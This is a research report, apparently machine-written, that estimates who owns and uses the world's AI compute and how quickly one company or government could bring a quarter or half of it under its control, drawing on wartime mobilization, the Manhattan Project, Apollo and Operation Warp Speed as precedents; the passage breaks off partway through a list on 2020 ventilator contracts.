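# How Quickly One Actor Could Gather a Large Share of the World's AI Compute

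## Who controls the world's AI compute, and what would it mean to mobilize it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips on which developers research, train and run AI systems. A handful of very large companies own most of it, but they split it among many uses and customers, and at the end of 2025 no single developer worked with more than about 15% of the world's total. Mobilizing compute means deliberately bringing a large part of it under one actor's direction and using it for one project. A company might try this to win a commercial race, or a government might try it to win a strategic one. How fast either could succeed depends first on how much compute exists, who has it and what it is being used for now.

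### Chips, data centres and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Each operation is a FLOP, and developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common AI chips. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research institute Epoch AI. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

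Owners install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings that run AI hardware as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. The largest data centre on its list in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which draws 1,246 megawatts. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI and now the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

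The chips do two main jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well on a mass of data. Inference runs the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Developers also use a great deal of compute for experiments that never become products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

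AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is misleading. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (1,979 trillion), then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

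The H100e measures theoretical computing speed. Performance on real work can differ widely from this because it also depends on how much memory a chip has and how quickly chips exchange data. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An actor with a quarter of the world's H100e may therefore have rather more or less than a quarter of the useful capacity, depending on which chips it holds.

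### Owning, using and commanding

"A company's compute" can mean what it owns, what it uses, what it could command in an emergency, or what it uses for its largest training run. These amounts can differ several-fold for the same company.

Ownership is the most concentrated. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e. Hyperscalers run very large fleets of data centres, and most of them rent out much of the capacity. The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and Meta had about 2.3 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Roughly a quarter belonged to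 other owners, including SpaceX, specialist cloud companies and many smaller buyers.

These figures are estimates because owners rarely publish inventories. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's disclosure that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch's median estimate for these is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings the Chinese share to between 8 and 9%. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses a separate count from customs and production records, gives a similar figure, with about 10% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in China and 72% in the United States.

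Chips start running some time after they are sold, because someone has to assemble the servers, ship them, install them and connect the power. In May 2025, CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported a gap of about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by the end of that year it reported a gap of weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a lag of one or two quarters between sale and operation. That implies about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

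The companies that build the most capable AI models, the frontier developers, used less than half of that. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips and compete with every other division for them. The table gives Epoch's September 2026 estimates, and the shares assume 16 million H100e running.

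| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

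The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38%. If only 12 million H100e were running, OpenAI's share would rise to about 15% and the total for the five would be just under half. The total would not pass half because a longer lag also shrinks the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch derives from the chips their parents bought. The SpaceXAI figure has the narrowest range because most of that company's compute was in two data centres that Epoch knows a lot about, Colossus 1 and 2. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, but converting gigawatts into H100e requires assumptions about its mix of chips. The figures for DeepMind and Meta involve a good deal of guesswork about how their parents divide up the chips.

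In an emergency, an actor might command more or less compute than it normally uses. Google DeepMind could command more. In the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch assumes that about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Google says half of that served Google Cloud. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind had 57% of the internal half, which gives the 1.58 million in the table. On the same guesses, about 0.7 million H100e went to Google's other products and about 1.1 million to outside cloud customers. Google could reassign the 0.7 million to DeepMind by an internal decision, but the 1.1 million is under contract to other firms, including Anthropic. DeepMind's emergency compute was therefore somewhere between 2.3 million H100e, if Google shut down its other products, and 3.4 million, if it also broke all its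 contracts with outside cloud customers.

Anthropic may command less compute than it uses. Roughly a tenth of its compute runs Claude models inside products that cloud companies host, and Anthropic may lack the operational control to move that capacity to research. The rest is in other companies' buildings. Compute can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Governments own and use very little of this compute, but the law may let them command a great deal of it. Estimates of how much compute an actor can command depend on interpretations of contracts and statutes, so they are much less certain than a count of chips.

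The largest known training run used a small part of the world's AI compute. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If we assume for illustration that the chips worked at a third of their peak speed, one H100 would do about 6.6×10^14 operations a second, and the run would need 8.8 million H100-days. The 615,000 H100e that xAI had at the end of 2025 could finish it in two weeks, OpenAI's fleet in five days, and all the AI chips then running worldwide in about 13 hours. Developers have disclosed little about their recent runs, so larger ones may well exist. Even so, an actor that doubled its compute would probably use much of it for experiments and for running many copies of models it already had, rather than put all of it into one giant run.

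### What the rest of the compute does

More than half of the compute running at the end of 2025 was used for something other than frontier AI. A large part runs recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Analysts estimate that these systems used roughly half of Meta's AI compute in 2025. They support Meta's advertising business, which brings in over $200 billion a year. Google has a similar business, and also needs compute for search, translation, maps and self-driving cars.

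Cloud customers use another large part. Some are smaller developers of language models. Others run open-weight models, which anyone can download, or build systems for images, sound, biology and robotics. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the hyperscalers' compute into cloud rental, internal AI laboratories and AI in other products, but does not rank them by size.

Little of this capacity is spare. AI data centres draw an average of 60 to 80% of the power they are built for, and idle time and maintenance account for the gap. An actor that wanted a lot of existing compute would have to displace work that somebody is paying for.

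### Why new chips matter as much as old ones

The end-2025 figures are a year old, which matters because the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If about 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025 (the difference between Epoch's 16 and 20 million) and sales kept to that trend, cumulative sales reached about 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026 and will be close to 50 million by the end of December. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 39 million H100e would be running at the new year.

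Data-centre records allow a rough check. In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, a little below the average of the five largest sites, that capacity would support about 16 million H100e. In September, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of global AI compute. If coverage was still near 44% in November, about 36 million H100e were running worldwide, but the total would be lower if the added sites had raised coverage.

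*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), a report in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, implies a higher world stock of 44 million H100e in July. It put the capacity of more than 60 very large sites at 12 million H100e and equated this with 27% of deployed compute. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so 44 million overstates what was running. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, used a world total of 20.2 million for the end of March. A range of 35 to 40 million running at the end of 2026 fits the evidence best.

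With growth this fast, new chips matter as much as existing ones. Of the 50 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, about 30 million will have been sold that year. A project that took over a quarter of the world's chips at the end of 2025 (5 million H100e) and then added none would hold a tenth a year later. A project that started 2026 with no chips but bought 40% of the year's output would end the year with 12 million H100e, or 24% of the total. An actor can therefore mobilize compute by redirecting existing chips, capturing new ones, or both, but if it only redirects existing chips, its share will shrink as new ones are sold.

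If growth slowed, as it might, the existing stock of compute would become more important relative to new additions. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, far faster than since. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips. Money also constrains growth, as spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output.

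### What counts as a large share

This report defines "a large share" by two thresholds, 25% and 50% of world compute. World compute is all the AI compute running when the share is measured, and an actor's share is the part it can use for its project. Google owns a quarter of all chips sold, but it does not pass the 25% threshold because DeepMind could use only about 10%.

The 25% and 50% thresholds are conventions, though not arbitrary ones. A quarter is about twice what the largest single user had at the end of 2025. At half, the project has as much compute as everyone else combined, so no alliance of rivals could outmatch it without new chips. A merger of all five frontier developers in the table would have held between 25% and 50%. A government that took over every AI chip on American soil would pass both thresholds, while the Chinese government would reach neither by taking over every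 chip in China.

With 35 to 40 million H100e running at the end of 2026, a quarter of the world's AI compute is 9 or 10 million H100e and half is 18 to 20 million. OpenAI's entire fleet a year earlier was 1.74 million. The thresholds rise with the world's stock. If it grew another 2.6-fold in 2027, a quarter would be about 25 million H100e by the end of that year.

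## How fast have whole industries been turned to a single purpose in war?

The closest precedent for a government taking over a large part of an industry is a war economy, and the biggest and best documented example is the United States between 1940 and 1944. By 1944 munitions took up roughly 40% of American manufacturing, according to Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025). The effort peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after President Franklin Roosevelt first called for mass production of weapons and just under two years after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

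### The American conversion

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States lacked the capacity to build them, as Ilzetzki (2023) recounts in *Learning by Necessity*. American factories built nearly 100,000 aircraft in 1944 alone.

Industry could easily take on the first orders. Unemployment was still around 17% at the end of the 1930s and many factories had spare capacity, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. But firms with good civilian customers had little reason to drop them. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, says that many suitable subcontractors had valuable ties to the car industry, so aircraft makers struggled to find any until the government cut back civilian car production. By the attack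 on Pearl Harbor, 19 months after Roosevelt's call, the United States had done barely 5% of its 1940–45 defence spending, by Field's count, and factories had finished only one in 12 of the aircraft they would build.

Roosevelt set up the War Production Board in January 1942 to direct industry, and it quickly ordered an end to civilian car production. The industry had built more than three million cars in 1941, and it stopped making them in February, within weeks of the order. It took far longer to get war production going.

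American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. The planes also became much bigger, so output by weight rose 45-fold over the four years, or about 2.6-fold a year. *The Production Record* estimates that floor space grew perhaps 12-fold and the workforce perhaps 16-fold, so much of the gain came from better methods. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

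Managers were harder to find than money. The government paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and converting the aircraft industry's plants, and the new capacity was virtually complete within a year of Pearl Harbor, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. But the five leading airframe companies, which employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938, employed an average of over 100,000 each at the end of 1943. According to one study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to train and organize managers was one of the main limits on the speed of expansion.

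### From decision to full rate

William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, helped run the early production effort. He expected installing the machine tools to take 18 months and reaching peak output to take another 18, according to Quigley, writing for the Warfare History Network. The best-known factory of the war came close to that schedule.

In April 1941, Ford broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, on a plant to build B-24 bombers on a moving assembly line. The plant finished its first complete bomber 17 months later, in September 1942. Monthly output was only about 30 in January 1943 but passed 400 in the spring of 1944. At full rate the plant finished one bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant Manual, 1943-1944*. Ford had more trouble than it expected adapting car-making methods to aircraft. It started production later than most other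 airframe makers and needed more help from them than it had planned.

Shipyards produced their first results sooner. In January 1941 Roosevelt announced an emergency programme to build 200 cargo ships, the first of the type later called Liberty ships. The *Patrick Henry* was the first to enter service, at the end of December, about 240 days after workers laid its keel. By 1943 the average was about 40 days, and one crew launched a ship in under five days as a publicity feat. American yards delivered about 1.1 million deadweight tons of merchant shipping in 1941, 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943.

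When the American synthetic rubber programme began, the manufacturing method was known but there were almost no factories. The government ordered a few small plants in the spring of 1941, then greatly expanded the programme after Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90% of the natural rubber supply. It chose a styrene-butadiene rubber that the German company I.G. Farben had developed in the late 1920s and licensed to Standard Oil of New Jersey, as Rockoff (2025) explains in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. The first plant started up in April 1942. American output of all synthetic rubbers rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to 22,000 in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and 750,000 in 1944, about as much rubber as the country had used in a year before the war.

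| Programme | Decision to first output | First output to full rate | Growth during the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bombers | 17 months from groundbreaking | about 19 months | roughly eightfold a year |
| Liberty ships | 12 months | about 24 months | all merchant tonnage: sevenfold in 1942, 2.4-fold in 1943 |
| Synthetic rubber | about 12 months | about 2 years | tenfold in 1943, threefold in 1944 |
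| All military aircraft | already in production | 46 months from Roosevelt's call | doubling each year on average |

The growth rates in the last column are highest where output started near zero, so they are a poor guide to how fast an established industry can grow. The intervals are more alike, since the three new programmes all took at least a year to produce anything and then another 18 months to two years to reach full rate.

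### How Washington divided up the steel

Even with factories built, managers still needed materials, and in 1941 and 1942 they competed fiercely for them. The government first responded with priority ratings. Officials rated each military contract by importance, and manufacturers had to finish higher-rated work first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the ratings lost their meaning. Officials tended to give every contract the top rating, A-1, so that they could not be blamed if one finished late. Prime contractors could rate their orders to subcontractors, and they also tended to choose A-1. Soon the rating only entitled its holder to look for materials.

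In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones, up to AAA. This could not solve the problem for long, because ratings ranked orders without limiting how much anyone could order. By the spring of 1942 the system had broken down. Its first replacement, the Production Requirements Plan, required manufacturers to report their contracts and their stocks of many materials so that the War Production Board could decide how much each could buy. The board had too few staff to process the reports.

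The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The army, the navy and other large users, called claimant agencies, told the War Production Board how much they needed. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount, and the agency had to cut its programme to fit. Agencies divided their amounts among their main contractors, who passed shares to subcontractors. Each share carried a number that companies used like a ration ticket when they ordered from a mill. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

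In the fourth quarter of 1943, for example, agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of 15.4 million. It allotted 16.7 million, about 85% of the request. The board promised more than it expected the mills to make, apparently to keep them working at full capacity.

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, designed the plan within six weeks of becoming the board's master planner, TIME reported that week. The plan then took eight months to come fully into force, beginning on a trial basis in April 1943 and becoming compulsory in July. Eberstadt's papers suggest that finding staff slowed it, since the files on the plan deal almost entirely with the search for people who knew how to control materials and would move to Washington.

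Many historians credit the plan with America's success in war production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late, because munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime maximum when the plan became compulsory. Using statistical tests, they find that growth sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, with no general acceleration when the plan arrived. Agencies also failed to hand out some of the steel the board had allotted to them, which would be unlikely if steel had still been very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which generous government prices and financing drew firms and workers into war production. Alcoa, for example, was slow to add capacity until the government offered it contracts with good profits and little risk. Aluminium production then tripled between 1941 and 1943.

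This is convincing evidence about total output but weaker evidence about allocation, because the plan could have changed which weapons got the steel without changing how much the country produced. The historian Alan Milward thought that without the plan there would have been too little steel for landing craft. Allocation would matter more to a compute project, since its first aim would be to move chips from other users to itself.

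### How fast munitions output grew

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* examines the munitions output of the main countries in the war. In most of them, output grew at an instantaneous rate of between 20% and 45% a year. In the United States the rate was as high as 80%, from a much lower base relative to its economy. These rates treat growth as compounding continuously, so a rate of 40% increases output by about 49% in a year (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49), and a rate of 80% increases it by 123%.

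We can check this using the estimates in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988), which value each country's combat munitions at 1944 American prices. The growth rates below are calculated from those estimates.

| Country | 1940 ($ billion) | 1944 ($ billion) | Instantaneous rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 42 | 83% | 130% |
| Japan | 1 | 6 | 45% | 57% |
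| Soviet Union | 5 | 16 | 29% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 | 11 | 29% | 33% |
| Germany | 6 | 17 | 26% | 30% |

Output grew unevenly over the four years. American output more than quadrupled in 1942, nearly doubled in 1943 and rose by only about a tenth in 1944. German output did not grow at all in 1941, when Hitler still expected short campaigns, and grew fastest from 1942 to 1944. The Soviet Union had prepared for a quick conversion by spreading defence orders through civilian industry before the war, so many ordinary factories could already make weapons. Harrison considers this one of the keys to its wartime mobilization, which succeeded despite the German invasion.

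The same figures show how quickly one country can gain share. In 1940 the United States made 9% of the combat munitions produced by the five countries in the table and Canada. Its share rose to 16% in 1941, 38% in 1942 and 46% in 1943, so it passed a quarter of annual output in 1942 and never reached half. Its share of all the weapons in existence would have risen more slowly, because its rivals began with large stocks.

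### The aircraft programme of 1917–18

The United States had tried something similar a generation earlier, with much poorer results. It entered the First World War in April 1917 with an aircraft industry that had built only a few hundred planes the year before. In July Congress voted $640 million for aviation, and officials planned to have about 22,000 aircraft by mid-1918. When the war ended in November 1918, squadrons at the front had only about 200 American-built combat planes, all of them DH-4s, a British bomber design. No American-designed fighter saw combat, and most American pilots flew French planes.

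Engine production went much better. Engineers designed the Liberty engine in mid-1917, and American factories, including those of several car makers, had built more than 13,000 by the Armistice. Car makers already knew how to build engines in quantity, and the Liberty was a single standard design. Airframes were less familiar to American industry. Officials had to choose among European designs that were changing quickly, and engineers had to redraw the DH-4 for American production methods and fit it with the Liberty.

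Bad management made the result worse, but the original schedule was never realistic. The first American-built DH-4s arrived in France in May 1918, 13 months after the declaration of war, so first output took about as long as it would in 1941 and 1942. Well over a thousand had reached France by the Armistice. If the programme had followed Knudsen's later estimate of 36 months, it would have reached full production in mid-1920, but the army needed the planes in 1918.

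### The cost of changing over

Firms lose time and skill when they change what they make. Rockoff repeats the economic historian Alexander Field's example of the Ford Motor Company, whose production fell from 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year when it switched from the Model T to the Model A in 1927. Field thinks something similar happened across American manufacturing during the war. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) estimates that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. In his account, sudden changes of product disrupted production, and shortages led factories to hoard materials and work intermittently.

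This goes against the popular story that factories learned to make weapons ever more cheaply. Ilzetzki offers the strongest evidence for that story, using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants. The military sent more orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly, so simply comparing plants would be misleading. Ilzetzki instead looked at changes in demand for whole classes of aircraft, such as heavy bombers, because these depended mainly on military strategy. For every extra 1% of demand, a plant's productivity rose by about a third of a percent, and it rose most in plants already working near capacity. These plants improved their methods, subcontracted more work and kept absenteeism down.

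Both findings could be right. Field gives the example of a factory that builds B-24 bombers, stops to retool, and then builds the larger B-29. The cost per plane falls steadily for each model, but a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. Whether the factory became more productive overall depends on how much more a B-29 was worth, and no market existed to set that value. Some of the learning credited to factories may also have happened elsewhere. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, attribute only about half of the wartime fall in costs to accumulated production experience, and the rest to a general trend over time.

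Even if Field is right, the loss was small compared with the gain in munitions. A fall of 3.7% a year for three years comes to about 11%, while American munitions output rose more than ninefold over the same period. Rockoff accepts much of Field's case and finds it encouraging, because if the United States converted its economy through hard work and heavy spending rather than a miracle, it could do something similar again.

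### What carries over to AI compute

AI chips that are already running are much easier to convert than a car plant. During the war, the car industry used new plants as well as refitted ones. Willow Run was a new building, and Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* lists several of the industry's other war plants as new construction. Trucks are a better comparison for AI chips. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested each class of munitions for a jump in growth after Pearl Harbor and found one in nearly every class except combat and motor vehicles. They point out that the army could take trucks directly from civilian production lines, without new factories or a complete conversion.

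A chip that ranks advertisements can run AI experiments the next day if engineers load different software and data. Redirecting compute therefore skips most of the year or more that wartime factories needed before their first output. Someone would still have to order the old work to stop, which took weeks for cars in 1942, and engineers would have to make scattered chips useful to one project. The order may be harder to give than it was then, because the War Production Board had wartime powers and public support, and a company or a government at peace would have neither. It would also have less unused capacity than Roosevelt had in 1940, since little AI compute sits idle.

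A car factory could never be refitted to make leading-edge chips, and Davidson cites estimates that building a chip factory takes two to five years. In a race lasting a year or two, a project would therefore have to get most of its new chips from production lines that already exist or are nearly finished. For this reason, Davidson gives the munitions record little weight, and guesses that the number of chips would grow by about 25% a year (an instantaneous rate of about 22%) once governments and companies were trying as hard as they could to expand production.

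That guess leaves out improvements in each chip. AI compute sold has recently grown 2.5-fold a year in peacetime, an instantaneous rate of 92%, which is faster than American munitions production grew between 1940 and 1944. Some of this growth comes from better chips and some from production capacity switching from other chips to AI chips. An emergency programme might struggle to raise total output any faster, so it would mainly affect the capture rate, the fraction of new compute that goes to the project.

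The history of wartime rationing is more useful here than the growth rates. If a government gave AI projects first claim on chips, every agency and contractor would have a reason to call its work an AI project, just as they had a reason to claim A-1 ratings during the war. Fixed allotments would work better, and they suit compute because officials can count it in chips and hours. Officials would also deal with far fewer firms. By one estimate, the wartime aircraft industry had more than 162,000 subcontractors, whereas five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. Eberstadt's plan took eight months to go from announcement to full force, most likely because experienced staff were hard to find. A compute plan that covered a handful of owners could probably start within weeks, if the government had the legal authority and the owners cooperated.

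## How fast have single crash programmes absorbed national resources?

The Manhattan Project reached its peak rate of spending two years after the US Army took it over, and the Apollo programme took four to five years to reach its peak. Even then, each used less than 1% of American output. Both are closer precedents for an AI project than a general war mobilization is, because in each, one organization had to draw scarce inputs away from other users.

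### The Manhattan Project

The American government spent only about $15 million on nuclear fission research between 1939 and 1941, as Wellerstein notes in *The Manhattan Project*. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a report recommending full-scale plants, and in August the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to build them.

The Manhattan Project's monthly spending rose from $24,000 in September 1942 to $2 million in January 1943 and $68 million in November 1943, then peaked at $111 million in August 1944. These figures come from accounts compiled by the historians Hewlett and Anderson, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Spending therefore passed half its peak rate after 15 months and reached the peak after 24.

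The Manhattan Project spent $939 million in 1944, about 0.4% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives the same share but dates the peak to 1946, when spending had fallen to $281 million. An early estimate put the cost for 1942 to 1944 at $148 million, but the project spent $1.3 billion in those years. Congressional leaders let it continue without knowing what it was for.

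The workforce grew just as fast, from almost nobody in August 1942 to 125,310 people in June 1944. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, and 17% among those at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the war ended, roughly four times the peak workforce.

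The first test took place on 16 July 1945, 35 months after the Army took over and 11 months after spending peaked. Most of the money went on factories for making enriched uranium and plutonium. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* attributes 52% of spending up to the end of 1945 to two plants at Oak Ridge, 21% to Hanford, and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Nobody knew which production method would work best, so the Manhattan Project's engineers built several kinds of plant at once. They also skipped the usual pilot plants, which saved time but led to repeated shutdowns and troubleshooting in the full-size plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In June 1942 the project's scientific leaders expected a bomb in 1944, but it was the summer of 1945 when they had enough material for three.

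### How the project got scarce inputs

Roosevelt wanted the atomic bomb to come before every other war programme, but officials gave the project an ordinary priority rating to avoid attracting attention. The Manhattan District's official history of the priorities programme (1947) records that the project began in July 1942 at AA-3, the same rating as other war construction. Along with other construction projects, it rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944.

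From September 1942 the project could also use AAA, the highest rating, for any item it could not otherwise get in time. It needed the AAA rating in early 1943, when it wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric and 80% of the company's orders were already rated AA-1. Only one liaison officer in Washington could authorize an AAA rating for the project, and he had to report each use to the Army and the War Production Board within 24 hours.

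By March 1946 the project had used AAA ratings for about $77 million of orders, between 3 and 4% of its total spending. Even so, it accounted for 41% of all AAA orders by value in the five months from October 1944. Tight control probably spared AAA the fate of the A-1 rating.

Some materials were so scarce that the project looked for substitutes. The magnets in Y-12, one of the uranium plants, needed thousands of tons of copper, but the Army needed copper for shells, so the Treasury agreed to lend silver instead. The first estimate was 6,000 tons, and the final amount was 14,700. According to Reed's *Bullion to B-fields*, contractors melted and cast the silver between October 1942 and September 1944. The project returned all but 67 tons after the war, according to Y-12's *Our Hidden Past*.

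Used equipment often arrived sooner than new. Early in 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery. Project officers heard that the government was cancelling contracts at the Brewster aircraft factory on Long Island. They stationed a man in the factory to stop anyone else from removing the tools and kept Army trucks ready to take them west. Los Alamos got all 70. In total, the project obtained about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones, and almost all its construction machinery came from other government projects.

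The Manhattan Project used less electricity than many accounts suggest. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, later wrote that Oak Ridge used a seventh of all the power generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against official records and found that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its busiest month, or 0.9% of national generation. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional supplier, since Oak Ridge's lines could carry 310 megawatts, about an eighth of that system's capacity. Colossus 2 draws four times that much today.

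At its peak the Manhattan Project employed only about 0.2% of the American labour force, but Wellerstein cites an estimate that in 1943 it was using over half of the Army's construction labour and steel.

The nuclear programme took a larger share of some inputs after the war. Its new plants in the 1950s needed more than 11% of a year's American nickel production and about a third of a year's stainless steel, according to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, as quoted in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. By 1957 the programme used 6.7% of the country's electricity. This expansion took most of a decade, as capital investment rose from $1.4 billion in 1947 to almost $9 billion in 1955.

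### Apollo

President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing in May 1961. NASA spent about $0.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended a month later and $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, its peak. Its annual spending passed half that peak in fiscal 1964, between two and three years after Kennedy's speech.

The peak of about 0.8% of GDP covers everything NASA did. Apollo received $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, or about 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service puts NASA's total funding that year at $4.5 billion, but this appears to include only research and development. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, about three-fifths of the space budget from 1960 to 1973 went to Apollo and related programmes.

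Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after the speech and three years after spending peaked. NASA had money and political support, but it needed time to design and test machines that nobody had built before. To save time, its managers decided in 1963 to fly all three stages of the Saturn V together on the rocket's first flight rather than test them one by one. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA did not launch another crew until October 1968, a delay that more money would have done little to shorten.

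By a common estimate, Apollo's guidance computer also used about 60% of the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1963. One customer could buy so much of the output because the industry was new and tiny. Buying 60% of today's AI chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The United States has since tried to return to the Moon with less urgency. Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. Projections in The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* put the cost of its successor, Artemis, at about $105 billion up to its first landing, which is planned for 2028, 11 years after the programme began.

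### Vaccines and ventilators in 2020

Operation Warp Speed was a peacetime crash programme that aimed to supply 300 million COVID-19 vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. The American government launched it in May 2020 and by mid-August had committed about $10 billion to six vaccine candidates.

Normally a company waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production. Under Warp Speed, companies equipped factories and made doses while trials were still running, and the government agreed to bear the loss on most candidates if they failed. Pfizer paid for its own development but had a federal order for 100 million doses that depended on approval. Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, seven months after Warp Speed began, and Moderna's a week later.

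Supply still took months to build up. Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, and total deliveries reached 300 million around the end of April. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies were short of factory capacity, materials and skilled staff. By December 2020 the government had put priority ratings on 18 of their supply contracts. The rush also led to waste. AstraZeneca's vaccine never received American authorization, and a contractor's plant in Baltimore spoiled up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's.

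Ventilators were an easier manufacturing problem, because working designs already existed. The contracts show how long a rapid conversion took:

- General Motors and the ventilator maker Ventec signed a contract on 8 April 2020 for 30,000 machines by the end of August. They had started work in March, shipped the first machines in mid-April and finished on time.
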